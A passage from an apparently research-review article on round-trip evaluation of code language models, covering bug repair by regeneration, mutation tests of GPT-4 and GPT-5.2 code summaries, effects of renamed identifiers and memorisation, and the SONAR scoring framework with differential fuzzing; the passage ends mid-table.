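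GPT-4 used round trips to fix 30 HumanEval-Java bugs that none of the ten models in the earlier study had repaired directly. Those models had at most 6.7 billion parameters, so GPT-4 may have succeeded because it is a stronger model, not because of the round trip. The study didn't test this by asking GPT-4 to fix the same bugs directly. The paper mentions that other researchers fixed all 40 QuixBugs programs with GPT-3.5, compared with 30 by round trip, though they allowed 200 attempts per bug.

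Vallecillos Ruiz and colleagues recommend using round trips alongside other methods, and there is still a reasonable case for doing so. A direct repair usually edits the suspicious line, while a round trip rewrites the whole function and may produce a different algorithm with no counterpart to the faulty line. For example, one QuixBugs function counts the 1s in a binary number. The reference solution removes one 1 at a time, but several models wrote a loop that checks each digit.

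### What else the round trip changes

Rewriting the whole function also has drawbacks. It removes the original comments and often the programmer's style. Candidates that passed every test had an average BLEU score of only about 40 out of 100 against the reference fix, whereas the buggy code was usually very similar to that fix. A reviewer therefore has to read a new function, even when changing one line would have fixed the bug.

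Some of the new functions were slower than the reference solution. One fix for a program that finds prime factors tries every number up to the input, although it could stop at the square root. Other candidates left out a helper function or took a different number of inputs, so the tests could not run.

Most candidates were much worse than that, and the great majority of those that failed passed fewer than a tenth of the tests. The method therefore works only with a test suite that can identify the rare good candidate and that includes a test exposing the original bug. A programmer with such a suite already knows that something is wrong and could tell the model so.

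The study also doesn't measure how often a round trip breaks correct code, because every function in it starts out faulty. Its formal criterion for success is that more functions pass after the round trip than before, so fixing one function is enough. When Muennighoff and colleagues put correct Python solutions through a round trip with GPT-4, more than a third failed afterwards.

### Purpose, typical code or memory

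A successful fix could mean that the model inferred what the broken code was for, but the model could also have written the code that usually goes with the function's name or reproduced a memorized solution.

The case of `largest_prime_factor` fits all of these. The buggy version stores a remainder where it should store a factor. StarCoderBase described it as returning the largest prime factor of the number, which is the correct purpose but only restates the function's name. The signature used for regeneration also contained the name. The study could have tested whether the description contributed anything by hiding the name, or by regenerating the function from the signature alone, as Allamanis and colleagues do to calculate the lift, but it did neither.

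Some of StarCoderBase's new versions also call a helper named `is_prime`, which was in the original file but not in the description or the signature. Vallecillos Ruiz and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had seen the Python benchmark or similar textbook code in training.

The models' mistakes often make code more like its typical version. For example, one function checks whether round brackets match, but a description of it mentioned several kinds of bracket, as in the familiar version of the exercise, and the new code checked for all of them. The bugs that models fixed most often were in common exercises, such as finding a greatest common divisor. On Defects4J, where many functions are specific to one project, GPT-4 fixed only 24 of 219. This result can't show how much typicality matters, because those functions also depend on project code that the model couldn't see.

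A passing fix can follow from a misunderstanding. The function `smallest_change` counts how many items in a list must change for it to read the same in both directions. The larger InCoder model described the problem badly and wrote code with a variable called `coins`, apparently interpreting "change" as money. The code compares each item with its mirror image and adds one whenever the first is smaller. Each mismatched pair comes up twice, once in each order, but the first item is smaller in only one of them, so the code counts the pair once. The answer is right, but the fix is no evidence that the model knew what the function was for.

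The effect of temperature seems to contradict the simplest form of the hypothesis. If the most probable code is bug-free, a model should repair best at temperature 0, where it nearly always picks the most probable next token. Instead, GPT-3.5 fixed 77 bugs at 0 and 130 at 1.0, and GPT-4o-mini rose from 94 at 0 to a peak of 138 at 0.6. The team suggests that randomness helps a model avoid translating literally. A simpler explanation is that ten candidates at temperature 0 are nearly identical, so the model effectively gets one attempt instead of ten. The share of individual candidates that pass would be a fairer measure.

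Memorization is hard to rule out. The team relies mainly on HumanEval-Java, which other researchers created after every model except GPT-4o-mini had been trained. Its bugs were new, but its correct programs are Java versions of Python solutions that had been public since 2021, so a model that remembered the Python could write the fix without having seen the Java. In the other three collections, 0.03% of the candidates matched the reference fix exactly. This rules out widespread word-for-word copying, but a model could still have remembered an algorithm and changed the variable names.

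Research on whether models have memorised these collections gives mixed results. *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (2024) found that one older model correctly predicted 82% of the five-token sequences tested from Defects4J, a strong sign of leakage. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) gradually renamed the variables in buggy programs and measured how sharply eight open models' repairs got worse. The decline was less sharp for Defects4J than for the other repair collections, including QuixBugs. StarCoder, for example, repaired a QuixBugs program with its original names but failed after enough of them had changed.

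Djiré and colleagues mostly read the Defects4J result as a sign of generalisation, but add that a model might tolerate small changes to code it has seen many times. Either way, round trips repaired few Defects4J bugs, so leaked fixes did little to help. Familiarity more plausibly explains the QuixBugs results, since those algorithms are common in textbooks.

On these short, well-known problems, the evidence favours the explanation that a familiar name prompts the model to reproduce familiar code. The explanations overlap, since a model has to recognise what a broken function is meant to do before it can replace it with the usual version, but this is easy when the model can see the name.

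### When a repair is a failure

If a round trip is judged by functional equivalence, repairing a bug counts as a failure. Suppose `second_largest` contains `[-3]` by mistake. A model passes if it describes the function as returning the third-largest value, but fails if it says "second-largest", as the programmer intended.

Allamanis and colleagues avoid this conflict by starting from code that passes its tests. The conflict returns whenever the regenerated program is judged against the original program's output. In IdentityChain, for example, some chains that began with a wrong program may have broken because the next program was right, but the self-consistency score counts a repair the same way as a new bug.

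In the repair study, larger models generally fixed more bugs, and stronger models also tend to score higher on round-trip correctness. Both tasks depend on the ability to write working code, so a ranking of models can hide the conflict between the tasks. The conflict appears only in individual functions, where the same change can't count as both a repair and a faithful copy.

Translation has the same problem. *Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2025), a survey, reports that GPT-4 sometimes produced a correct program when translating incorrect Python, and praises its reliability for this. But a team that compares old and new output would have to investigate each such case as a discrepancy. *BabelCoder* (2025), a translation system, checks its plain-language description against the source program and tries to repair any mismatch, which would include a bug that the description had quietly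 corrected. Refactoring is also meant to preserve behaviour, but *RefactorAssist* (2026) reports that models often change it.

Later repair systems usually tell the model that the code is faulty. *Summary-Mediated Repair* (2025) stays closest to the original idea. It suggests that a model's summary of code may capture the expected behaviour and leave out a slip such as `<` for `<=`, which makes the summary useful for repair. *Specification Vibing for Automated Program Repair* (2026) assumes instead that a description of buggy code contains the bug, so its system first corrects the description, using evidence such as how the rest of the project calls the function. *Project Prometheus* (2026) works out the intended behaviour from the failure report and checks it before writing a fix. The last two systems sensibly use information from outside the function, since nothing in `sorted(set(xs))[-3]`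 shows that the 3 is a mistake.

Round trips also introduce faults that programmers can use. Hamidi (2026), in *Round-Trip Mutation Testing*, produces faulty variants of code by turning it into a statement of its intent and back, then uses these variants to choose tests. Four tests chosen this way detected, on average, over four times as many faults as four chosen with conventional mutations. With 30 tests, the method detected 1.7 times as many.

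## Altered code: whether descriptions follow what a program does

When a round trip removes a bug, the description has often stated what the programmer intended rather than what the code did. This is useful for repairing the code, but it misleads readers who want to know what the code does. Researchers measure how often this happens by deliberately changing a program's behaviour and checking whether the model's description changes too.

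Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, ran this test on OpenAI's GPT-4. One of their programs uses a heap, a structure that keeps its smallest item at the front of a list. This function looks that item up:

```python
def get_min(self):
    if not self.heap:
        return None
    return self.heap[0]    # the mutation changes 0 to -1
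```

The mutated version uses the index −1, which picks the last item. For a heap stored as [2, 5, 9], it returns 9, while the original returns 2. GPT-4 described both versions as returning "the smallest element in the heap".

### How the mutation test works

The test has four steps:

1. The model gets the original program with the request "Explain the following code snippet in plain English."
2. A researcher makes one small change that alters the program's behaviour.
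3. The model explains the changed program in a fresh session, so it can't refer back to the original.
4. A person compares the two explanations. The model passes if that person can identify the change from them.

The team used three types of mutation. A statement mutation deletes, repeats or moves a line. A value mutation changes a constant or a parameter, such as the 0 in `get_min`. A decision mutation changes an arithmetic or logical operator, for example from `==` to `!=`.

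The first experiment used 12 Python programs at four levels of complexity, and GPT-4 wrote most of the code. Each program had 27 mutants, so each row of the table, which covers three programs, includes 81 mutants. A class is a bundle of data with the functions that work on it, and a multithreaded program runs several tasks at once.

| Type of program | Changes that GPT-4's descriptions revealed |
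|---|---|
| Single function | 76.5% |
| Single class | 33.3% |
| Several classes | 28.4% |
| Several classes, multithreaded | 17.3% |

Two researchers graded every pair of descriptions and agreed on 96.6% of them. Neither the type of mutation nor its position in the program made a statistically significant difference.

Complexity may not be the only cause of the steep decline in the table. The changes that GPT-4 caught were in programs with a median length of 60 lines, and the ones it missed were in programs with a median of 116. The request was the same single sentence for every program, so descriptions of longer programs probably had fewer words per line. Each row is also based on only three programs, and the team's statistical test treated the 27 mutants of each program as unrelated.

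The experiment didn't test changes that leave the program's behaviour the same, such as renaming a variable, so it can't show whether GPT-4 also revises its descriptions when it shouldn't.

### Omitted detail and assumed intent

Khatib and colleagues found that descriptions failed in two ways, one of which was omitting the detail that had changed. One program uses Kruskal's algorithm, which finds the connections with the lowest total weight that link a set of points. Its helper function finds the representative of the group a point belongs to. A mutation made the helper return nothing, which breaks the program. Both times, GPT-4 wrote that the function "finds the root" of the group and didn't mention a return value. The team counted both descriptions as accurate but too loose. That seems generous, since most readers would expect a function that finds something to return it.

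In other descriptions, GPT-4 assumed the programmer's intent and stated it as fact. The team deleted the line `j += 1` from merge sort, and GPT-4 still wrote that the index goes up. In a hash map, which looks up values by key, they changed `size / capacity` to `size * capacity`, and the description still mentioned "size divided by capacity". A third program listed customers with their wallet balances. The altered version printed the contents of their shopping carts but kept the label "Wallet: ", and GPT-4 based its description on the label.

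The two failures need different remedies. Asking for more detail might fix an omission, but "size divided by capacity" is already detailed and still false. The paper doesn't report how many failures were of each kind, so we can't tell how much of the drop to 17.3% came from GPT-4 misdescribing the code and how much from skipping over it.

Describing the assumed intent of code can also be useful. A model that sees faulty code while writing tests may write tests that accept the fault. The method in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) avoids this by having a model describe the intended behaviour and telling it not to quote the code, which might be buggy. The model then writes tests from the description without seeing the code. GPT-4's description of the mutated `get_min` would work well here, because a test for the smallest element would expose the error.

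### What happens when the names change

Khatib and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 relies on names, typical code structure and common ways of writing an algorithm. Other researchers have tested the influence of names directly by changing them without changing what the program does.

In an early example, *Analyzing the Performance of Large Language Models on Code Summarization*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2024) had models describe Python functions and scored the descriptions with BLEU against comments written by programmers. CodeT5, a small model, scored 17.66 on the original code. Removing everything below the function's first line lowered its score to 13.94, and giving the function another function's name lowered it further, to 11.34.

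In LeadDev's *AI models can't understand code. Does that matter?* (2024), Hockenmaier concluded that such models "don't really understand the underlying logic of the code". The results for the largest version of Llama 2 fit that conclusion less well. A false name lowered its score by only 1.2 points, while removing the keywords, operators and punctuation lowered it by 4.0, so the model must have made some use of the code's structure. The BLEU scores may also exaggerate the effect of names, because the programmers' comments often repeat the function's name.

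*When Names Disappear* repeated the experiment in 2025 with much stronger models and replaced the names of classes, functions and variables throughout each program. The programs came from LiveCodeBench, a collection of solutions to programming contests, and ClassEval, a collection of practical Python classes such as the Minesweeper game whose summary turned into line-by-line narration. GPT-4o graded the descriptions, including its own, and the table gives the scores out of 100.

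| Model | ClassEval, original names | ClassEval, names replaced | LiveCodeBench, original names | LiveCodeBench, names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

The four models score almost the same on ClassEval with the original names but up to 18 points apart without them, so the names had hidden a real difference between the models. Scores fell much less on contest solutions. Their variable names have a median length of about two characters, compared with eight in ClassEval, so removing them took away little information.

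The researchers conclude that contest code conveys its purpose through its structure. Their example is a function that works like this one:

```python
def smallest_palindrome(text):
    chars = list(text)
    for left in range(len(chars)):
        right = len(chars) - 1 - left
        chars[left] = chars[right] = min(chars[left], chars[right])
    return "".join(chars)
```

For each pair of mirrored characters, the program writes the alphabetically earlier one in both places, so "ba" becomes "aa". With or without the original variable names, the model summarized the code as turning a string into a palindrome by changing characters symmetrically. That is true but omits the choice of the earlier character. If someone changed `min` to `max`, "ba" would become "bb" and the same summary would still fit. A description can therefore stay the same after renaming because it is too general to depend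 on the details, and such a description would fail the mutation test.

Conversely, a line-by-line narration loses points in *When Names Disappear* but would do well on the mutation test, so a model could improve on one while getting worse on the other.

### Names and predicting a program's output

*When Names Disappear* also had the models predict the output of programs, which shouldn't depend on names. The researchers used 37 of the more complex ClassEval programs and 96 from LiveCodeBench, and renamed everything in them in four ways. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged here over the four models.

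| Names | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| Plain placeholders, such as `var1` | 81.4 | 83.5 |
| Long strings of look-alike characters | 75.8 | 76.3 |
| Terms from another field, such as `adrenaline_fd` | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| Misleading, such as `compute_max` for a sum | 81.1 | 87.2 |

The researchers' explanation for the drops is that a familiar name helps the model recall an output it saw in training. To check this, they gave the programs new inputs and counted how often a model answered with the output for the old input. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did this 13 times with the original names, 5 with look-alike names and 2 with misleading ones. For Llama 4 Maverick, the counts were 9, 5 and 3.

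This is good evidence that names can trigger memorised answers, but memory can't explain everything in the table. DeepSeek V3 never gave an old output on LiveCodeBench, yet look-alike names lowered its accuracy there from 99.3% to 91.8%. Misleading names did the least harm on LiveCodeBench, though they should have done the most if models mainly relied on what names mean. Look-alike names did the most harm in both collections, perhaps because they make it hard to keep track of which variable is which, as they would for a person.

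The paper's conclusions don't quite agree. The abstract reports "consistent reductions" in predicting outputs, while the closing section calls behaviour-level results "largely invariant except where names are semantically active". Results that fell by an average of 14 points on LiveCodeBench are hard to call invariant, and that drop came from names that carry no meaning.

Misleading names did more harm in a later experiment. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared small open models with 50 computer science students at predicting the outputs of 20 short functions. The best model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, predicted 63.8% of outputs correctly with the original names, 64.2% with meaningless ones and 51.8% with misleading ones. The students' average fell only slightly with misleading names, from 40.5% to 38.0%. Students with the most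 programming experience improved from 40.5% to 55.6%, although that group was small. Le and colleagues think experts pay less attention to names and more to the code's structure.

False names can affect larger and newer models as well. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 reconstruct readable code from deliberately scrambled code, and wrong but plausible names survived in the result. A model could keep a false name and still reproduce the behaviour correctly, so this doesn't prove that the model misread the code. But the next person or model to describe the reconstructed code would start from the false name.

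### GPT-5.2 and two readings of its score

Khatib and colleagues ran a second experiment on code written by people. They took 50 programs from Less Basic Python Problems (LBPP), a collection designed to be harder than HumanEval, and made one mutation of each type in every program. The table gives the share of the 150 changes that each model's descriptions revealed.

| Type of mutation | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 |
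|---|---|---|
| Statement | 46.0% | 76.0% |
| Decision | 44.0% | 88.0% |
| Value | 58.0% | 92.0% |
| All | 49.3% | 85.3% |

The team considers GPT-4's 49.3% an improvement on its 38.9% average in the first experiment, and attributes it to the fact that most LBPP programs are single functions. But in the first experiment GPT-4 caught 76.5% of the changes in single functions, so it did 27 points worse on comparable programs. The earlier programs may have been easier for GPT-4 because it had largely written them, or the LBPP problems may be harder.

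The paper dates GPT-5.2 to January 2025 and credits the improvement to 14 months of development. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) is dated December 11, 2025, 25 months after the release of the GPT-4 version in the study. The longer interval doesn't change the size of the improvement.

GPT-5.2 might also have done better with step-by-step reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, the model accepts a temperature setting only when reasoning is off, as it is by default. The team's procedure sets the temperature to 0, so if the team followed it, GPT-5.2 answered without reasoning first.

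The most natural reading of the 85.3% is that GPT-5.2 follows what a program does much better than GPT-4. Khatib and colleagues also suggest, more sceptically, that the model may be recognising code that departs from a familiar pattern. In more than 48% of the cases where GPT-5.2's description revealed the change, it used wording such as "bug", "should be" or "will crash". Contest-style problems have standard solutions, and a mutation often breaks them in an obvious way.

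GPT-4 sometimes did this too. One mutation made merge sort divide a list at a third of its length instead of half, and GPT-4 called the 3 a mistake and said it should be 2. A model could produce that answer just by recalling the usual form of merge sort. Following the program's behaviour would require working out that a two-item list now splits into an empty list and itself, so the function keeps calling itself until Python stops it with an error. Saying that the number should be 2 is therefore different evidence from saying that the code will crash, but the paper counts them together.

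The team adds that in many cases both models mentioned the change but still described the program as if it worked as intended. These cases count as successes because a reader can identify the change. So GPT-5.2 revealed the change in 85.3% of cases, but probably described the new behaviour correctly in fewer.

Mutations that produce another ordinary program could help decide between the readings. If the −2 in `second_largest` becomes −3 and the function's name is hidden, the code returns the third-largest distinct value. Nothing in the code looks wrong, so a model that only spots oddities would find none. The same is true of changing `min` to `max` in the palindrome function. The study doesn't separate mutations like these from the conspicuous ones.

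Memorisation could also favour GPT-5.2. LBPP's problems were checked to make sure they didn't overlap with existing training data, but the benchmark was published in 2024, after the tested version of GPT-4 came out and before GPT-5.2 did. If GPT-5.2's training data included the original solutions, the changes would be easier for it to detect.

A third possibility is that GPT-5.2 just narrates the code in more detail. That would fit its misses, 12 of 22 of which were statement mutations, because a narration can mention a changed number or operator but not a line that has been deleted. Comparing the lengths of the two models' descriptions would be a simple way to check, but the paper doesn't do this. The team also didn't test GPT-5.2 on the larger programs where GPT-4 did worst, though they expect its score to fall there too.

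### Whether regeneration is too noisy for this test

The grading took so much work that the team used only one model on the first set of programs. A round trip could automate the grading by regenerating code from each description and running tests on it. Khatib and colleagues decided against this because "the noise introduced by the re-generation process could obscure" whether the description had captured such a small change.

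Good evidence supports their concern. Hamidi, who uses round trips to produce faulty code on purpose, had GPT-4o-mini describe and regenerate 40 functions from real Python projects, ten times each. Only 0.25% of the new programs matched the original code's behavior in tests when the descriptions were broad, and 2% when they were precise. About three in ten couldn't run. If someone mutated one of these functions and the round trip failed, they couldn't attribute the failure to the mutation, because the unmutated function would almost certainly have failed too.

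However, this was a small model, and the functions depended on other parts of their projects that it wasn't given. Regeneration works much better on self-contained code, and GPT-4 could already rebuild most HumanEval functions from its own explanations in 2023. Dristi and Dwyer report 90% overall agreement between human annotations and their scores for descriptions. Most of those scores depend on regenerated code.

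The objection is also weaker than it looks, because the new program's output matters only on inputs where the original and mutated programs differ.

### A round trip on mutated code

Suppose a model sees the original version of `get_min` and describes it as returning the smallest element. The code regenerated from that description returns `self.heap[0]` and passes every test, whether the model read the index or only the function's name. More tests wouldn't show which, because the function does what its name suggests.

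If the model sees the mutated version but describes it with the same sentence, the regenerated code again returns `self.heap[0]`. On [2, 5, 9], it outputs 2, while the mutant outputs 9. The table shows four possible outcomes. The code is what a competent programmer might write, with the function's name hidden.

| Description of the mutated function | Regenerated code returns | Output on [2, 5, 9] | Likely explanation |
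|---|---|---|---|
| "Returns the smallest element" | `self.heap[0]` | 2, like the original | Assumed intent |
| "Returns an element of the heap" | `self.heap[0]` | 2, like the original | Omitted detail, then a guess |
| "Returns the last element in the list" | `self.heap[-1]` | 9, like the mutant | The description includes the change |
| "Returns the last element in the list" | `self.heap[len(self.heap)]` | Error | A mistake in regeneration |

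The test needs an input for which the original and the mutant return different outputs. On a heap that contains only the number 4, both return 4, so the test would miss the false description. A researcher can find suitable inputs automatically by running both programs on many inputs and comparing the outputs.

Inputs on which the two programs agree help filter out noise. A regenerated program that fails on the single-item heap or the empty one is broken in some unrelated way, and the researcher can discard it. Suppose eight of ten programs regenerated from one description pass this check, and seven of those eight return 2 on [2, 5, 9], exactly as the original does. Random mistakes are unlikely to produce that output seven times.

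The regeneration step could still be at fault, since a model given the description "returns the last element" might write code that returns the smallest. To check this, the researcher can write a correct description of the mutant by hand and regenerate from that. If the code still behaves like the original function, the model is correcting the description instead of following it. The function's name should be hidden because it could also lead the model to restore the original behaviour. Some descriptions report a change but call it a bug, so the instructions should say to reproduce the behaviour as it is, including any faults.

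The program repair experiments came close to this test, but they left the function's name visible, so they can't show whether the intent was assumed in the description or guessed during regeneration.

*CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) is a working tool that uses a similar comparison to find outdated documentation. A model writes tests from a function's documentation, and the tool runs them on the existing code. A failed test could mean that the documentation is wrong, or only that the test is, so the model also writes a new version of the function from the documentation. The tool reports a problem only if the new code passes at least one test that the existing code fails, and fails none that the existing code passes.

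Kiecker and colleagues give the example of a function in a widely used Java library that checks whether a text begins with any of several others. Its documentation said that capitalization doesn't matter, but in the code it does. When they asked GPT-4.1 mini directly whether the two were inconsistent, it usually said no. A test based on the documentation would expect "HELLO World!" to match "hell". The existing code fails such a test, and new code that follows the documentation passes it. In other software projects, their tool found 13 inconsistencies that nobody had reported, and developers have since fixed 10 of them.

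The tool is designed to raise fewer false alarms, even though it will miss some problems as a result. The task is easier in a round trip on mutated code, because running the original and the mutant gives the correct outputs, and no model has to infer them from prose.

A description that only restates the code would still pass this test. For example, "return the item at index −1 of `self.heap`, or None if it is empty" would receive full marks for the mutant, even though it omits the function's purpose. A test of description quality therefore also needs some way to measure abstraction.

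## SONAR: scoring a description by the programs regenerated from it

In August 2026, Dristi and Dwyer published SONAR, a framework that scores a description of code separately for correctness and abstraction. A description such as "return the item at index −1 of `self.heap`" can score well on correctness, because the right program can be regenerated from it, but badly on abstraction, because it doesn't state what the function is for. SONAR tests descriptions by having the same models regenerate code from each one, whereas earlier round trips mostly tested models.

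The researchers wanted to know what makes a description useful to a model, because coding tools increasingly take descriptions as input for other tasks. They also wanted to avoid the usual method of comparing a description with a programmer's comment, since the comment may be incomplete or ambiguous.

### The four scores

For a function x and a description s, a model writes a new function x̂. It sees the description, the original function's name, the names and types of its inputs, its return type and any imports. Correctness is the share of test inputs T on which the two functions give the same output:

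$$C(x,s) = \frac{|\{t \in T : x(t) = \hat{x}(t)\}|}{|T|}$$

Suppose the description of `second_largest` is "return the second largest value" and the model writes `sorted(xs)[-2]`. This function differs from the original only when the largest value occurs more than once. In random lists of five whole numbers from 0 to 9, that happens about 23% of the time, so Correctness is about 0.77. If the numbers run from 0 to 999, it happens in about one list in 400, so Correctness is above 0.99. The penalty for leaving out "distinct" therefore depends heavily on the test inputs.

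For Abstraction, three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and OLMo-32B-Instruct) each write three programs from the description. Their instructions are to keep any implementation details it contains and to make their own choices about everything else. If the description dictates a method, the nine programs should look alike. If it states only the behaviour, they have room to differ. Nine programs form 36 pairs, and Abstraction is 1 minus the average similarity of those pairs:

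$$A(x,s) = 1 - \frac{1}{36} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{sim}(\hat{x}_i, \hat{x}_j)$$

The similarity of two programs is the average of two overlaps. The first is between their structures, including the order of execution and the flow of data. The second is between the words and symbols in their code, excluding comments, Python keywords and anything in the signature or imports given to the models. Each overlap is the number of items the programs share divided by the number of distinct items across both.

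Three programs are enough to show the calculation:

```python
sorted(set(xs))[-2]
sorted(set(xs), reverse=True)[1]
max(x for x in xs if x != max(xs))
```

If we count only names and numbers, the first two programs share two of five items, `sorted` and `set`, so their overlap is 0.4. The `max` version shares nothing with either. Suppose the structural overlap is 0.6 for the two sorting programs and 0.2 for each of the other pairs. The similarities are then 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, which average 0.23, so Abstraction is 0.77. If the description had specified the set, the sort and the index, all three programs might have been `sorted(set(xs))[-2]`, and Abstraction would be 0.

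Conciseness measures how much of the description a model can cut without changing the regenerated program's behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash writes three shortened versions, and each gets a compression ratio:

$$r_i = 1 - \frac{|s_i|}{|s|}, \qquad N(x,s) = 1 - \max_i r_i$$

If a shortened version leads to a program that behaves differently, its ratio is 0. "Return the second-largest distinct value in the list" has eight words, and "second-largest distinct value" has three. If both lead to programs that behave the same, the ratio is 5/8 and Conciseness is 0.375. The shortened version's program is compared with the program from the full description, not with the original function, so a wrong description can still be concise.

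Fluency is a measure of how predictable the text is to GPT-2, an early language model.

### Fuzzing as a test of equivalence

Few functions in the usual collections of code and descriptions come with tests, so SONAR compares programs by differential fuzzing. A fuzzer automatically generates many inputs, and the original function and the regenerated one both run on each input. The original's outputs serve as the right answers, so nobody has to work them out separately.

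Dristi and Dwyer describe the method in *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics* (2025). A fuzzer produces raw bytes, which rarely make a sensible input. For example, if a function takes a sorted list and its length, the numbers must be in order and the length correct. GPT-4 drafted such rules for each problem, and the researchers checked them by hand. Each pair of functions then ran on 2,000 inputs, and the score was the average of five such runs.

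One of the paper's examples shows why comparing the programs' text is inadequate. A function checks for palindromes by looking for mirrored characters that differ, and changing its `!=` to `==` breaks it. The broken version is 0.99 similar to the original in text and structure, while a correct one-line rewrite is only 0.48 similar. The paper gives the broken version a functional similarity of 0, which is too low for a varied set of inputs because both versions return False for every odd-length string that isn't a palindrome, such as "abc".

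Fuzzing also finds differences that ordinary tests miss. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (2026), Dristi and Dwyer had six models rewrite Python programs from three benchmarks to make them faster or simpler. Fuzzing found that 933 of the 3,538 rewrites analysed had changed the program's behaviour. Of these, 202 (about 22%) passed the benchmarks' own tests. The tests in APPS, which has about 21 per problem, missed as large a share as those in MBPP, which has three.

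Fuzzing used to take a lot of manual work, including for SONAR. *DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, October 2026) has a model write the code that turns bytes into valid inputs, then checks and repairs that code automatically. In tests on 500 pairs of programs, the tool detected every faulty program that differed from the original by one small edit, but only 92% of the faulty programs that a person or model had written separately. Regenerated code is also written separately, so 92% is the better guide to how well fuzzing would detect faults in a round trip.

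Averaging over inputs can also give a useless program a high Correctness score. For example, a function that always returns False agrees with a palindrome checker on nearly every random string. To prevent this, the input rules must produce plenty of palindromes. DIFUZZI's input code does something similar for a search function by sometimes choosing a target that is in the list.

### Agreement with human judgements

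In the main experiment, eleven models described 500 Python functions: all 164 from HumanEval and 112 each from MBPP and two collections with more complex code. To check the scores for correctness, abstraction and conciseness, Dristi and Dwyer took 100 pairs of descriptions for each quality, with each pair describing the same function. Two of the paper's authors independently chose the more correct, more abstract or more concise description, and only the pairs on which they agreed counted. The table shows how often each scorer gave the higher score to the description they both preferred.

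| Scorer | Correctness (84 pairs) | Abstraction (86 pairs) | Conciseness (89 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SONAR | 96% | 87% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60% | 77% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 76% | 62% |

SONAR has a large lead on correctness, which makes sense because it runs code while the two judges only read it. On abstraction, it leads Claude Opus 4.8 by about nine pairs. The figures probably overstate how well all three scorers do, because dropping the pairs on which people disagreed or were unsure removes the hardest cases.

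The judges' results on correctness look little better than chance, but the procedure may be part of the reason. The people compared two descriptions side by side, whereas each judge scored every description separately from 0 to 1. If a judge gave both descriptions the same score, the pair counted as a miss, and the paper doesn't report how often this happened. Asking the judges to choose between the two descriptions would have been a fairer comparison.

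### What the function's name gives away

The regenerating model is always given the function's name and signature, and SONAR doesn't correct for what the model could have written from those alone. If the description of `is_palindrome` is "processes the text", the model will probably still write a correct palindrome checker, and this useless description will get a Correctness score of 1. The lift in the 2024 round-trip test does correct for this.

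Nobody has measured how much guessing adds to SONAR's scores. The models that Allamanis and colleagues tested seldom regenerated a HumanEval function correctly without a description, but those models are much weaker than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which SONAR uses to regenerate code for Correctness. Allamanis and colleagues also gave no credit for partly correct programs, whereas a poor guess can still match the original on many of SONAR's inputs.

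Unusual code is much harder to guess. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, gave models a function's signature and the code before it, but no description. They chose functions with specific logic, such as fixed values for particular cities, and counted a function as reproduced if at least 80% of the outputs matched. OLMo-3-32B, from the same family as one of SONAR's generators, reproduced at most 6.3% of functions in any collection before its later training on that code. After that training, it reproduced another 1.0% to 3.4% in a visibly different form that a search for copied text would have missed.

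More than half of SONAR's functions come from HumanEval and MBPP, whose familiar exercises should be the easiest to guess. Guessing can also distort the measure of conciseness. If the model has learned that `second_largest` usually calls `set`, it may write the same program whether or not the description contains "distinct", and SONAR will then count a necessary word as padding.

Dristi and Dwyer list the models' prior knowledge among the threats to their results but don't test its effect. They could test it by hiding each function's name and scoring an empty description.

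### Changing the generator

SONAR is meant to judge descriptions, so it has an independent model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, regenerate the code. This also guards against compensating errors, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash's own descriptions, since it is one of the 11 describing models.

To see how much the choice of model matters, the researchers rescored 1,000 descriptions with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and then OLMo-32B-Instruct instead of Gemini. Correctness scores changed by an average of 0.042 with Qwen and 0.055 with OLMo, and their rank correlations with the original scores were 0.89 and 0.88. Conciseness scores were a little more stable, with correlations of about 0.94 when the generator changed and 0.92 to 0.93 when the model that shortens the text changed.

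These results suggest that SONAR can separate good descriptions from bad ones without depending much on one generator. Comparing models with similar scores is riskier. Gemini's average Correctness is 0.88 and Kimi K2.5's is 0.87, a gap much smaller than the typical change in a single score. Such changes may cancel out over many descriptions, but the paper doesn't report whether the ranking of the 11 models stayed the same, or whether Gemini's average fell when another model regenerated the code.

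Stable scores also don't show that the generators were using the descriptions. If all three can write `is_palindrome` from its name, their scores will be similar however bad the description is.

Different models can make the same mistakes. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems. About two-thirds of the pairs of programs failed on the same tests significantly more often than chance would predict. The overlap was smaller between programs from different models, but still well above chance. An independent generator therefore makes compensating errors less likely but can't rule them out. A good description can also score low if all the generators tend to get the task wrong.

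### Predicting performance on other tasks

Dristi and Dwyer then tested whether descriptions with higher scores are more useful to models. They took 50 functions from HumanEval and 50 from MBPP and used the descriptions for four tasks:

- **Translation:** a model writes a Java program from the description of a Python function.
- **Optimisation:** a model writes the fastest program it can from the description.
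- **Test writing:** a model sees the description and the signature and writes ten checks of the function's output.
- **Retrieval:** a search model uses the description of a Python function to find its Java equivalent.

The table gives rank correlations, averaged over three models per task. The last column gives the highest correlation among five older metrics, which compare the description with one written by a person.

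| Result | Correctness | Abstraction | Best older metric |
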